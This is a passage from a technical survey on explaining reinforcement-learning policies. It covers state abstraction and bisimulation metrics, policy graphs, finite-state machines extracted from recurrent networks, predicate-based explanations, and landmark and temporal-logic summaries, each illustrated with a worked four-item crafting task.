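Exact equality is too strict for most realistic tasks, where no two states may match exactly. A tiny change in one probability is enough to stop two states from being bisimilar. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore allow a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$|Q^*(s_1,a) - Q^*(s_2,a)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every action } a$$

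With rewards between 0 and 1, they proved that a policy planned with such groups loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ of value in any state. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the bound is $200\varepsilon$. No policy can have a value above 10, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.05. Their bound for grouping states with similar rewards and transitions is much weaker. Even with only eight states, it is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0007. Both are worst-case bounds, and actual losses can be far smaller.

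Being within a tolerance is also not transitive. With a tolerance of 2 in the four-item task, state 0010 can be grouped with either 0011 or 0111, but those two differ by 3 and cannot share a group. The abstraction therefore depends on which pair is merged. Either merge would be bad for explanation, since the agent makes item 4 in 0010 and item 1 in the other two states. A bound on lost reward does not ensure that the states in a group share an action. Rounding the action values into bins of fixed width restores transitivity, but it can put two nearly equal values in different bins.

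A bisimulation metric avoids a fixed cut-off by measuring how far apart two states are:

$$d(s,t) = \max_a \Bigl( |R(s,a) - R(t,a)| + \gamma\, W_d\bigl(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P(\cdot \mid t,a)\bigr) \Bigr)$$

$W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance, measured by $d$, that probability must move to turn one distribution of next states into the other. In a deterministic task, it is the distance between the two next states. Bisimilar states have $d = 0$, and, as *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes, $d$ is never smaller than the difference between the states' best values.

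The maximum over actions makes this metric pessimistic. With $\gamma = 0.9$ in the four-item task, the distance between 0011 and 0111 is 9, when the largest possible distance is 10. The worst case is to make item 2 once and then try to make item 1 forever. From 0111 this finishes the task on the second step, but from 0011 it never does. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) therefore introduces on-policy bisimulation, which follows only the given policy:

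$$d_\pi(s,t) = |R(s,\pi(s)) - R(t,\pi(t))| + \gamma\, W_{d_\pi}\bigl(P(\cdot \mid s,\pi(s)),\, P(\cdot \mid t,\pi(t))\bigr)$$

Now the distance between 0011 and 0111 is 0, because from both states the agent makes item 1 and finishes. The distance between 0000 and 0010 is 1.71, which equals the difference between their discounted values. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) uses this fixed-policy form to study the consistency of language-model agents.

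On-policy bisimulation suits explanation better, but it still compares rewards rather than actions, so the distance between the two doors with their left and right exits would be 0. *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that comparing rewards can also separate states in which the agent behaves identically. Its policy similarity metric replaces the difference in rewards with the difference between the best policy's actions in the two states. If the metric used the agent's own policy instead, 0000 and 0010 would be at least 0.9 apart, because the agent's second actions from them differ, and 0011 and 0111 would stay together.

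## Graphs of abstract states

Readers of a state abstraction also need to see how the agent moves between groups. In a policy graph, each node is a group, or abstract state, and each arrow is an observed move between groups, usually labelled with a probability. Readers can follow the arrows from a starting node to see what the agent is likely to do over a whole episode.

For most agents, researchers don't have the exact values and transitions that made states in the four-item task easy to group, so they build policy graphs from recordings of the agents' behavior.

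### Clusters on a t-SNE map

In *Visualizing Dynamics*, Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor (2016) drew a policy graph on top of a t-SNE map of a DQN's activations. Zahavy and colleagues developed this into the semi-aggregated Markov decision process (SAMDP). It merges states into groups, as older aggregated models do, and replaces single actions with skills that can last any number of steps, as older semi-Markov models do.

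Each of the 120,000 recorded game states becomes a point with three coordinates, namely its two positions on the map and the network's estimate of its value. The method then groups the points with a variant of k-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre and moves each centre to the average of its points. Ordinary k-means ignores time, so an agent can seem to jump into another cluster for a single step. The variant also considers the $w$ points before and after $x_t$ in the same episode:

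$$c(x_t) = \arg\min_i \sum_{j=t-w}^{t+w} \lVert x_j - \mu_i \rVert^2$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the centre of cluster $i$. Suppose three successive points on a line are at 0, 6 and 0, and the centres are at 0 and 10. The middle point is nearer to 10, so ordinary k-means would put it in the second cluster. With $w = 1$, the sum of squared distances over all three points is 36 for the first centre and 216 for the second, so the middle point goes in the first cluster.

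A skill is a move from one cluster to another. Its length $k_{ij}$ is the average number of steps the agent spends in cluster $i$ before it enters cluster $j$, and its reward $R_{ij}$ is the discounted reward earned on the way. $P_{ij}$ is the share of departures from cluster $i$ that lead to $j$. Each cluster then has a value in the usual sense:

$$v(c_i) = \sum_j P_{ij}\left(R_{ij} + \gamma^{k_{ij}}\, v(c_j)\right)$$

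The result depends on the number of clusters, the window $w$ and the random start of k-means. Zahavy and colleagues therefore built many candidate graphs, with 15 to 25 clusters and $w$ from 1 to 7, and compared them on four criteria for which lower values are better.

| Criterion | Quantity | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Value error | $\lVert v - v_{\text{SAMDP}}\rVert / \lVert v \rVert$ | Cluster values close to the network's own |
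| Inertia | Total squared distance from points to their nearest centres | Compact clusters |
| Intensity factor | Moves out of clusters relative to moves inside them | Long skills |
| Entropy | $-\sum_i \lvert C_i\rvert \sum_j P_{ij}\log P_{ij}$ | Clusters with few exits |

They ranked the candidates on each criterion and looked for one that came first on all four. If there was none, they looked for one in the top two on every list, then the top three, and so on.

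The entropy criterion would detect the fault in the three-group version of the four-item task, where the even fork after "make 4" has one bit of entropy. The four-group version has no forks, so its entropy is zero.

None of 10,000 graphs built from random clusters beat the chosen one on all the criteria. This is a weak test, because random clusters ignore both position and time and so are bound to have high inertia and short skills. It shows that the structure did not arise by chance, but not that the time-aware method is better than ordinary k-means. Any distortions in the t-SNE map also affect the clusters.

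A maze experiment shows that the clusters depend heavily on the coordinates used to represent states. The agent had to fetch a ball and return, so its outward and return routes overlapped, and clustering by position mixed the two trips. When the researchers moved the return states into a mirror image of the maze, the clusters matched the stages of the journey. To do this, they had to know that carrying the ball mattered. For Atari games, they relied on the DQN's activations to make such distinctions.

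In Breakout, the graph recovered most of the stages the researchers found by hand. Each node displays the average of its screens. In the earlier version by Ben Zrihem and colleagues, the average for a node with one main exit clearly showed the agent digging the left tunnel, while the averages for two nodes with many exits were confusing.

Zahavy and colleagues also tested whether a graph could warn an operator to take over from the agent. They built it from 100 games and estimated two sets of transition probabilities, $P^{+}$ from the highest-scoring games and $P^{-}$ from the lowest-scoring ones. In each of 60 new games, they pressed a hypothetical "eject button" once the moves so far were more likely under $P^{-}$:

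$$\prod_{t} P^{-}_{c_t c_{t+1}} > \prod_{t} P^{+}_{c_t c_{t+1}}$$

The average score in the games where they never pressed the button was higher than the average over all 60, by 36% in Breakout, 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pacman. These figures show that the graph helped to separate good games from bad ones, but they do not measure what an operator would gain by taking over, because nobody did so.

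### Splitting groups by their effect on value

Topin and Veloso build their abstracted policy graph from yes-or-no features instead of map coordinates, so each node has an exact definition. Their algorithm needs the policy, its value function and a set of recorded transitions, which can come from training.

1. Discard transitions in which the current policy would choose a different action.
2. Put the remaining states into one group per action.
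3. Compute how much each feature affects the value within each group.
4. Split the group that contains the most important feature into states with and without that feature.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no feature's importance exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$.
6. Draw an arrow for each observed move between groups, with its share of the moves as its probability.

The importance of feature $f$ in group $c$ is the size of

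$$I_f(c) = (q_{f0} - q_{f1})\sqrt{p_{f0}\,p_{f1}}$$

where $p_{f0}$ and $p_{f1}$ are the shares of the group's states without and with the feature, and $q_{f0}$ and $q_{f1}$ are the average values of those states.

In the four-item task, the "make 4" group contains 0000 and 0100, with a value of −3, and 0010 and 0110, with a value of −1. Half of these states include item 3 and half include item 2, so

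$$I_3 = (-3 - (-1))\sqrt{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12} = -1, \qquad I_2 = (-2 - (-2))\sqrt{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12} = 0$$

Topin and Veloso set $\epsilon$ to the smallest gap between the best and second-best action values, which is 1 in this task. The algorithm splits a group only if the importance exceeds $\epsilon$. Here the importance is also 1, so the group stays whole and the algorithm produces the three-group graph with its misleading fork. With $\epsilon = 0.99$, the algorithm splits the group on item 3 and produces the four-group graph, which predicts every action correctly.

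The trouble is more than a tie at the boundary. Topin and Veloso interpret importance as the expected change in value when a feature switches from 0 to 1. But adding item 3 changes the value by 2, and the importance is only 1 because the square root halves it. For rarer features, the square root is smaller still. If a share $p$ of the states have the feature, the difference in average value must exceed

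$$\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

before the algorithm separates them. With $\epsilon = 1$, that is 2 for a feature present in half the states, 3.3 for one present in 10% and about 10 for one present in 1%. A rare but dangerous condition could therefore stay hidden inside an ordinary node.

An item's importance also depends on how often each state is recorded. If the agent starts equally often from each of the eight unfinished states and every visit is counted, it visits 0010 and 0110 three times as often as 0000 and 0100, because it also reaches them from other starting points. The importance of item 3 then falls to $2\sqrt{3/16} = 0.87$, and even a threshold of 0.99 does not split the group. No threshold works for every set of recordings, so it makes sense to build the graph at several thresholds and compare the predicted action sequences with real episodes.

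Lowering the threshold does not help when features matter only in combination. Suppose a state's value is 0 if two switches are in the same position and −10 if they differ, and all four combinations are equally common. The average value is −5 whatever the position of either switch, so both switches have an importance of zero and the algorithm never separates the good states from the bad ones. This is a counterexample to Topin and Veloso's argument that a group mixing different kinds of state must have at least one important feature.

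When the splits work, they are easy to check. In an example with eight items, one node contains the states in which the agent holds items 2 and 3, and its action there is to make item 1. Items 2 and 3 are the ingredients of item 1, so a supervisor who knows the recipe can confirm that this action is sensible. The definitions also apply to states outside the recordings, which is why important features could be identified from the fifteen-item graphs using only a tenth of the states. Topin and Veloso attribute the errors to the algorithm always making the most important split first and never revising it.

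Their predictions of later actions were consistently correct in deterministic tasks. The graphs used for these predictions were built from a sample half the size of the set of unfinished states. The four-item task shows that this success isn't guaranteed, because it depends on the threshold.

The graphs stayed small as the tasks grew from 32 states to 1,073,741,824. Each extra item doubles the number of states, but the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items. Topin and Veloso suggest that a graph's size depends mainly on how many actions the agent needs to finish the task. They limited the number of actions needed to about twice the number of items, so the result may not hold for tasks with longer or more varied solutions. The largest task also required about 268 million sampled transitions, which a simulator can supply but a physical robot could not.

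### CAPS: decision-tree clusters with English labels

*CAPS* (Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries; McCalmone, Le and colleagues, 2022) presents graphs designed for people who know little about machine learning. The method uses fewer than 500 recorded steps. It accepts continuous features, such as speed, and policies that choose actions at random.

CAPS groups states with CLTree, an algorithm that scatters artificial points evenly among the real ones and trains a decision tree to tell them apart. Regions with mostly real points become clusters. Cutting the tree off nearer the root gives fewer, broader clusters, so users can choose how detailed a graph they want. Each data point includes the state's features and value and the agent's action.

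By default, CAPS chooses the tree height $l$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{\lvert C_l\rvert}\sum_{c \in C_l}\left(V(c) - \hat V(c)\right)^2 + \frac{1}{\lvert C_l\rvert}\sum_{c \in C_l} H(\Pi(c)) + \alpha \lvert C_l\rvert$$

$C_l$ is the set of clusters at height $l$, and $V(c)$ is the average value of the states in cluster $c$. $\hat V(c)$ is an estimate of that value from the clusters the agent moves to next. The middle term is the average entropy of the actions in each cluster, which is zero if the agent always takes the same action there. The last term penalises large graphs, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

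The published formula for the estimate is

$$\hat V(c) = \gamma \sum_{c'} P(c,c')\,V(c')$$

This leaves out the reward earned on the way to the next cluster. In the four-item task, the omission changes which graph does better on the first term.

| Groups | First term as published | First term with the reward added |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The action entropy is zero in both versions, and the size penalty is lower with three groups. The published objective therefore ranks the three-group graph first for any $\alpha$, although that graph predicts the agent's actions less accurately. With the reward added, the four-group graph ranks first if $\alpha$ is below one third. Omitting the reward matters less in tasks where most steps earn none.

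CAPS labels the nodes with yes-or-no statements written by the user, such as "at the bottom" or "moving left slowly". For each node, it keeps the statements that are true in more than a chosen share of the node's states. It joins these with "and" if they can be true together and are strongly correlated, and with "or" otherwise. Because CAPS adds the labels after clustering, poorly chosen statements make the nodes harder to understand but don't change the arrows.

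Some labels are too broad to be useful. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, one node's label describes an upright pole on a cart that is on the left or in the middle and moving left or right. An earlier method by Hayes and Shah accepts only statements that are true of every state in a node, and it produced no label for this node.

The graph for Mountain Car is more informative. The car must climb out of a valley, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up. At the bottom, the agent alternates between accelerating left, accelerating right and coasting, which builds momentum. High on the left slope, it usually stops accelerating and rolls down and across to the goal on the right. The graph shows this strategy in a few labelled nodes, and participants in McCalmone and colleagues' user study understood it better than graphs from the two earlier methods.

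CAPS highlights some nodes in red as "critical". For a stochastic policy, these are the 10% of nodes where the agent is most certain of its action. Certainty is an imperfect guide to importance, because an agent can be certain of its action even where any action would do. For a DQN, CAPS uses the gap between the highest and lowest action values, as HIGHLIGHTS does when it selects video clips.

McCalmone and colleagues measured fidelity over about 2,000 steps in each of five tasks. CAPS matched or beat both Topin and Veloso's method and that of Zahavy and colleagues in four of them. The exception was a small grid world where the agent's policy was so regular that Topin and Veloso's method could memorise the action for each state.

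*A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) adds two numbers to each node: the expected number of steps to the goal and the probability of failure. In Mountain Car, the node where the car is high on the left slope and moving slowly left has 47 expected steps remaining and a failure probability of zero. Users can also ask what would happen if the agent took a different action in a critical node. The program forces that action, lets the agent continue with its usual policy, and reports both numbers again. The failure probabilities come from a second neural network trained on about 100,000 examples, so this part needs far more data than the graph.

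### Finite-state machines from recurrent networks

A recurrent network chooses its actions partly from memory, so the same screen can lead to different actions at different times. A graph for such a network needs nodes that represent states of its memory. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extract a Moore machine, which has a finite set of memory states, each with one action. The current memory state $\hat h_t$ and an observation symbol $\hat o_t$ determine the next memory state:

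$$\hat h_{t+1} = \hat\delta(\hat h_t, \hat o_t), \qquad a_t = \hat\pi(\hat h_t)$$

The network's real memory is a list of continuous numbers, so the method first has to make it discrete. It does this with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it. Each unit in the compressed layer can output only −1, 0 or 1. Since a standard activation function rarely settles near 0, the researchers use one that is flat there:

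$$\phi(x) = 1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x)$$

They train one autoencoder on the network's memory and another on the features it extracts from each screen, and insert both into the original network. All information about the past and the present screen must then pass through the autoencoders' discrete codes. If performance drops, they retrain the combined network to match the original's action probabilities. Finally, they run the combined network, record every code and transition, and merge memory states with a standard minimisation algorithm.

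Koul and colleagues first tested the method on artificial tasks for which they knew the smallest correct machine. Some tasks needed only memory, some only the current observation and some both. The method recovered the correct machine in 11 of 12 settings. In the other, it produced 50 memory states instead of 10, and the agent was 98% accurate.

They then extracted machines from agents for six Atari games, using four combinations of code sizes per game. The ranges in the table cover all four.

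| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | Memory states before merging | Memory states after | Observation symbols after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

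The machines for Bowling and Freeway need only one observation symbol, so their actions do not depend on the screen. The Freeway agent always moves up. The Bowling agent makes a fixed series of moves and then repeats a loop, which is hard to notice by watching it play. In Pong, the current observation alone determines the next memory state, so the machine does not use memory.

The extracted machines scored much lower than the original networks in Breakout and Space Invaders because the autoencoders reconstructed rare situations badly. After clearing the first wall in Breakout, for example, the player must press the fire button to continue. The original network does this, but the extracted machine never does and runs out of time. Such a machine could closely match the network on most recorded steps and still miss an action it needs to continue the game.

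### What merging memory states hides

*Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2020) found that the smallest machines were hard to interpret, because screens that looked different to a person led to the same node. The minimisation algorithm preserves the machine's recorded behaviour but ignores meaning. It also leaves a blank for any pair of memory state and observation that never occurred, so two states can merge only because no recording shows them behaving differently.

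They therefore started from the unmerged machine and simplified only the drawing. They replaced each fixed sequence of states with a single arrow, unrolled loops that the agent travels only once, and combined parallel arrows. The remaining nodes are decision points, where the observation determines what the agent does next.

One Pong machine had a single decision point, which the agent reached once per point played and which led to one of three loops. To see what decided the loop, Danesh and colleagues compared pairs of screens with a method that divides the difference in a feature $f$ of the compressed code among the pixels:

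$$\sum_i S_i(o_1, o_2) = f(o_1) - f(o_2)$$

$S_i$ is the share of the difference that pixel $i$ accounts for. The screens were almost identical. The ball starts in a very slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the agent took a different loop in each. The choice of loop seemed to have no strategic purpose.

To test such suspicions, they removed branches one at a time, beginning with the least used, and sent the agent down the most common branch instead. They made each removal permanent unless the score fell by more than a set tolerance. They call this functional pruning. The table gives the scores of the extracted, pruned and minimised versions of one machine for each task.

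| Task | States extracted | Decision points | Decision points after pruning | States after minimising | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 384 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 21 / 21 / 21 |
| Bowling | 630 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 60 / 60 / 60 |
| Boxing | 1,097 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Breakout | 1,659 | 5 | 0 | 11 | 404 / 404 / 404 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 895 | 34 | 0 | 9 | 3,060 / 3,080 / 3,060 |
| Seaquest | 2,244 | 18 | 0 | 17 | 2,580 / 2,580 / 2,580 |
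| Space Invaders | 1,914 | 35 | 0 | 11 | 1,820 / 1,820 / 1,820 |
| CartPole | 7 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 500 / 500 / 500 |
| Acrobot | 12 | 9 | 2 | 3 | −77.1 / −80.7 / −80 |
| LunarLander | 1,389 | 249 | 230 | 19 | 204.9 / 197.3 / 147 |

In all seven Atari games, the pruned machine plays a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what is on the screen, without losing any points. This fits the earlier saliency study, which suggested that a Pong agent's winning shot was a memorised series of moves. It also adds to the case against inferring an agent's strategy from saliency maps.

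The finding seems to contradict Koul and colleagues' conclusion that their Pong agent needed observations but no memory. Both can be true because these versions of the games are deterministic. If an agent always sees the same screens in the same order, either the current screen or the number of steps so far is enough to determine its action. Recordings of ordinary play cannot show which one the network uses. Pruning shows that the agent can play without the screen, but the original network did respond to it.

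The results differ for the control tasks, which have random elements. CartPole's pruned machine has two main states, one for pushing left and one for pushing right, and it switches from left to right when the pole's velocity passes a threshold. This strategy is understandable and depends on what the agent observes. But when Danesh and colleagues added randomness to Atari games, recordings of different episodes had few memory states in common, and the machines were not easy to analyse.

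### Averaged arrows, missing states and crowded graphs

The probability on an arrow is an average over the states in a node, so it depends on how often each state appears in the recordings. In the three-group version of the four-item task, where the policy is deterministic, "make 4" leads to "make 3" half the time if the agent always starts with nothing. With the same agent and groups, it does so a quarter of the time if the agent starts equally often from each of the eight unfinished states.

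Moore machines avoid this averaging because the observation determines which arrow the agent follows. But the observation symbols are codes produced by a neural network, so readers still have to work out what each one means.

Graphs can omit rare events. Zahavy and colleagues drop arrows with a probability below 0.1 and ignore skills shorter than two steps, which makes the graph tidier but may remove the path to an accident. The CAPS graph for CartPole has no node for a fallen pole, because the pole never fell in the few hundred recorded steps. This is some evidence that the agent is competent, but it doesn't show what the agent does when the pole is about to fall. Recording the agent from unusual starting states would fill some of these gaps.

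More recordings and finer groups also make a graph larger. Zahavy and colleagues found graphs with more than 25 clusters too cumbersome to analyse, and Liu and colleagues warn that Topin and Veloso's graphs can quickly become too large when policies are random or tasks are big. A good size can be hard to find. In LunarLander, the minimised machine has only 19 states but scores 147 instead of 204.9, probably because varied starting positions lead to situations that the recordings did not cover. The pruned machine scores 197.3 but still has 230 decision points. Danesh and colleagues could explain individual decisions, such as firing an engine at the start to steady the craft, but could not describe the whole machine concisely.

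## Descriptions built from human-readable predicates

A description built from predicates can answer a question about a policy in a sentence, whereas readers of a policy graph have to find the relevant part themselves. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, developed a system that gives such answers to people who work alongside robots. They point out that even co-workers who can inspect a robot's control code may learn little from it about the robot's behaviour, especially if statistical methods produced the policy.

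### From recorded states to a sentence

Programmers annotate functions in the robot's code, and whenever an annotated function runs, the system logs the state and the action. The designers also supply a vocabulary of predicates. Each predicate is a yes-or-no classifier with a phrase attached, such as "item 4 is missing". Applying all the classifiers to a state turns it into a row of 0s and 1s.

To describe when the agent takes action $a$, the system collects the states where it does so,

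$$T_a = \{s : \pi(s) = a\}$$

and looks for a short logical formula that is true in those states and false in the others. For this it uses Quine-McCluskey minimisation, a method that engineers originally used to simplify electronic circuits. The method repeatedly merges rows that differ in one digit and replaces that digit with a dash, meaning "either value".

In the four-item task, the agent makes item 4 in four states.

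| Stage | Patterns |
|---|---|
| Original states | 0000, 0010, 0100, 0110 |
| After one round of merging | 00–0, 0–00, 0–10, 01–0 |
| After two rounds | 0––0 |

No further merging is possible. The first digit is 0 in every state where the agent has a decision to make, so the program can ignore it. Only the last digit remains, which gives the formula "item 4 is missing". When several patterns remain, a second stage picks the smallest set that covers all the original states, and the formula joins those patterns with "or".

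A template then turns the formula into a sentence: "I make item 4 when item 4 is missing."

### Three questions

Hayes and Shah provide an algorithm for each of three kinds of question.

**When do you do X?** The system collects the states where the agent does X, minimises them and fills in the template, as above.

**Why didn't you do X?** The system finds states close to the current one in which the agent does X, and compares their predicates with those of the current state. Suppose the agent holds only item 3 and someone asks why it didn't make item 1. In the close states where the agent makes item 1, it also holds item 4, so the system answers, "I didn't make item 1 because item 4 is missing. I make item 1 when I hold items 3 and 4."

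To answer **"What do you do when Y?"**, the system translates Y into predicates, finds the matching states, groups them by action and describes each group. For "What do you do when you hold item 3?", the matching states are 0010, 0110, 0011 and 0111. The system answers that the agent makes item 4 if item 4 is missing and item 1 otherwise.

Such answers can reveal a fault to someone who has never seen the code. The first section described a faulty rule, "make 4 if it is missing, otherwise make 3", which never finishes the task. If asked when it makes item 3, an agent with this rule would answer "when I hold item 4". Anyone who knows that the agent can hold only one of each item would notice that the answer should also require item 3 to be missing.

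### Three case studies and two kinds of error

Hayes and Shah applied the system to a parts-delivery task with nine predicates, to CartPole with ten and to an inspection task with six. Their controllers included hand-written conditional logic, tabular reinforcement learning and deep reinforcement learning. The system works the same way for all of them because it uses only logged states and actions.

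They compared the generated text with an expert's descriptions. In CartPole, the two differed, but the generated text was not necessarily wrong. An expert might say that the controller pushes right when the pole falls right, which is how a sensible controller ought to work, while a trained controller may also respond to the cart's position and speed. Deciding which description is correct requires checking them against the recorded actions.

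A description is too broad if it covers states where the agent does something else (false positives). For example, "I make item 3 when item 3 is missing" also covers 0000 and 0100, where the agent makes item 4. A description is too narrow if it leaves out states where the agent takes the action (false negatives). "I make item 4 when I hold nothing" leaves out three of the four states where the agent makes item 4.

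Exact minimisation avoids both errors on the recorded states, provided the predicates distinguish those states, but it can still make them on unrecorded states. The first section described an agent that follows the correct policy until it holds item 2 and then tries to make item 2 forever. If it starts with nothing, it never acquires item 2, and the log contains only 0000, 0001, 0010 and 0011. A program that may count unrecorded combinations as states where the agent makes item 4 or as states where it does not will still produce "I make item 4 when item 4 is missing", which overstates the agent's behaviour. A program that always counts them as states where the agent does not make item 4 will add "and item 2 is missing". That is correct for this agent, but it would understate the original agent's behaviour if the log were the same.

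Exact descriptions also become harder to compute, and can become very long, as predicates are added. With $n$ predicates there are $2^n$ possible rows and $3^n$ possible patterns, since each digit of a pattern can be 0, 1 or a dash. Ten predicates give 59,049 patterns, and twenty give about 3.5 billion. Some formulas are long even after minimisation. If an agent acts only when an odd number of ten predicates are true, no two of its rows differ in just one digit, so no rows can be merged and the formula has 512 clauses. When a description would need too many clauses, Hayes and Shah's system replies that there are too many contexts to describe. This avoids misleading the user with a short, false description, but gives no answer in the cases where the policy is hardest to follow.

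Even a perfect set of answers omits the order of events. Answering "When do you make item 4?" groups the states exactly as the three-group abstraction does, so it puts states that lead to different second actions in the same group. A user could work out the order by asking about each new state in turn, but would need to know what each action does.

### Landmarks on the way to a goal

A landmark summary directly describes the order in which a policy reaches its waypoints. *TLdR* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2020) uses the example of a digital assistant that plans a trip from home to a flight. The full policy has a branch for every delay, but its summary could be a list of waypoints: the station, the shuttle station, the airport, gate 10 and the plane.

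A policy landmark is a fact that becomes true at some point in every run of the policy that reaches the goal. If $\tau$ is such a run, then $f$ is a landmark when

$$\text{for every } \tau \text{ there is a state } s \in \tau \text{ in which } f \text{ is true}$$

The summary also records which landmarks always come before others. Some landmarks are necessary for the task, because no policy could reach the goal without them. Others are specific to the policy, such as being in a taxi when the policy always takes one, even though a traveller could reach the airport by other means.

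Sreedharan and colleagues find landmarks without listing every run by turning the policy into a simpler planning problem. Each state the policy can reach becomes one action. The action requires the facts true in that state and adds any new facts the policy's next move could make true. No action removes a fact. For an agent that starts the four-item task with nothing, the planning problem has four actions.

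| State | Facts required | Facts added |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | none | item 4 |
| 0001 | item 4 | item 3 |
| 0010 | item 3 | item 4 |
| 0011 | items 3 and 4 | item 1 |

Existing planning software then finds the facts that every solution requires. In this example, they are item 4, then item 3, then the goal, item 1. Sreedharan and colleagues proved that every landmark found this way is a landmark of the real policy, because each real run has a matching solution in the simpler problem. The simpler problem may also have solutions that match no real run, so the method can miss landmarks. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a larger encoding that finds all of them, but used the smaller one in their experiments.

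A list of single facts can also omit steps. In this example, the agent makes item 4 twice, because making item 3 uses up the first one. The summary "4, then 3, then 1" includes item 4 only once, because it never disappears in the simplified problem. Sreedharan and colleagues' definition allows landmarks that combine facts, such as "the agent holds items 3 and 4 together", which would reveal the missing step to anyone who knows the recipes, but their method extracts only single facts.

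They tested it on problems from planning competitions. The table gives averages and leaves out facts that belong to the start or the goal.

| Task | Task landmarks | Policy landmarks | States the policy can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle Tireworld | 0 | 6.25 | 3,973 |
| Exploding Blocksworld | 5.2 | 8.8 | 104.8 |
| Tireworld | 0.8 | 1.8 | 13.6 |
| Elevator | 4 | 7 | 13.2 |

In Triangle Tireworld, the summary consists entirely of policy landmarks because the task has no landmarks of its own. In Exploding Blocksworld, where a block may explode when the agent puts it down, one policy could reach 362 states. That policy's landmarks showed the order in which the agent would achieve the five parts of its goal.

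Sreedharan and colleagues also asked people to summarise a policy by picking four facts from a list of 13. After excluding people who misunderstood the policy, the researchers had 41 participants, and 125 of their 164 choices (76%) were landmarks. Five or six of the 13 facts were landmarks, so about 38% to 46% of random choices would have been landmarks. People therefore tend to pick landmarks as subgoals, though the study did not test whether a list of landmarks helps them predict an agent's behaviour.

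The definition of a landmark covers only runs that reach the goal, which is a serious gap for anyone assessing safety. A policy that succeeds once in a hundred attempts can have the same landmarks as one that always succeeds. The method also needs a known model of the task and a policy stored as a table, which rules out most agents that learn from pixels. If a task is nearly deterministic, almost every fact along the way becomes a landmark, so Sreedharan and colleagues recommend starting with the task's own landmarks.

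A policy's different strategies may share few landmarks. If the traveller sometimes takes a taxi and sometimes the shuttle, neither is a landmark. *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) addresses this by grouping recorded runs by strategy and finding the states that all runs in each group pass through.

### Formulas about time

Temporal logic can express both what an agent achieves and what it avoids. It adds operators for time to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". $\mathcal{F}\,p$ means that $p$ is true at some moment ("eventually"), and $\mathcal{G}\,p$ means that $p$ is true at every moment ("globally"). For an agent that starts the four-item task with nothing,

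$$\mathcal{F}(\text{holds item 1}) \wedge \mathcal{G}(\neg\,\text{holds item 2})$$

means that it eventually makes item 1 and never holds the useless item 2. A list of landmarks cannot express the second half.

Researchers have inferred such formulas from agents' behaviour since at least *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017). Searching for a formula that all the recorded runs satisfy favours formulas so loose that almost any run satisfies them. *On Generating Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Yuasa, Tran and Sreenivas, 2023) avoids this by considering how an agent would act if the formula were its goal. Its formulas have one "eventually" part for the task and one "globally" part for the constraints.

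1. Start from a random formula.
2. Train a new policy to satisfy it.
3. Compare the new policy's action probabilities with those of the policy to be explained.
4. Do the same for each neighbouring formula, which differs in one respect, such as whether a predicate is negated or whether it belongs to the task or the constraints.
5. Move to the best neighbour, and repeat until none is better.

If no neighbour is better, the search also tries some neighbours of neighbours before it stops. The whole procedure runs from several random starts.

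The training reward comes from the formula's robustness $\rho$, which measures the margin by which a run satisfies the formula. For a predicate of the form $f(s) < c$, the robustness is $c - f(s)$. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the minimum and "or" takes the maximum. "Eventually" takes the maximum over time and "globally" takes the minimum over time. Suppose a robot must come within 0.3 of a goal and stay at least 0.2 from a hazard. At three successive steps, its distances from the goal are 3, 1 and 0.2, and its distances from the hazard are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.4.

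$$\rho(\mathcal{F}\,\text{goal}) = \max(-2.7,\,-0.7,\,0.1) = 0.1$$

$$\rho(\mathcal{G}\,\neg\text{hazard}) = \min(0.3,\,0.05,\,0.2) = 0.05$$

The robustness of the whole formula is the smaller number, 0.05, so the robot barely satisfies it. During training, a small automaton tracks which parts of the formula the agent has satisfied, and the agent receives rewards based on robustness as the automaton advances.

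The comparison in step 3 gives each formula $\phi$ a score:

$$U(\phi) = -\sum_i w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\phi(\cdot \mid s_i)\,\Vert\,\pi(\cdot \mid s_i)\bigr)$$

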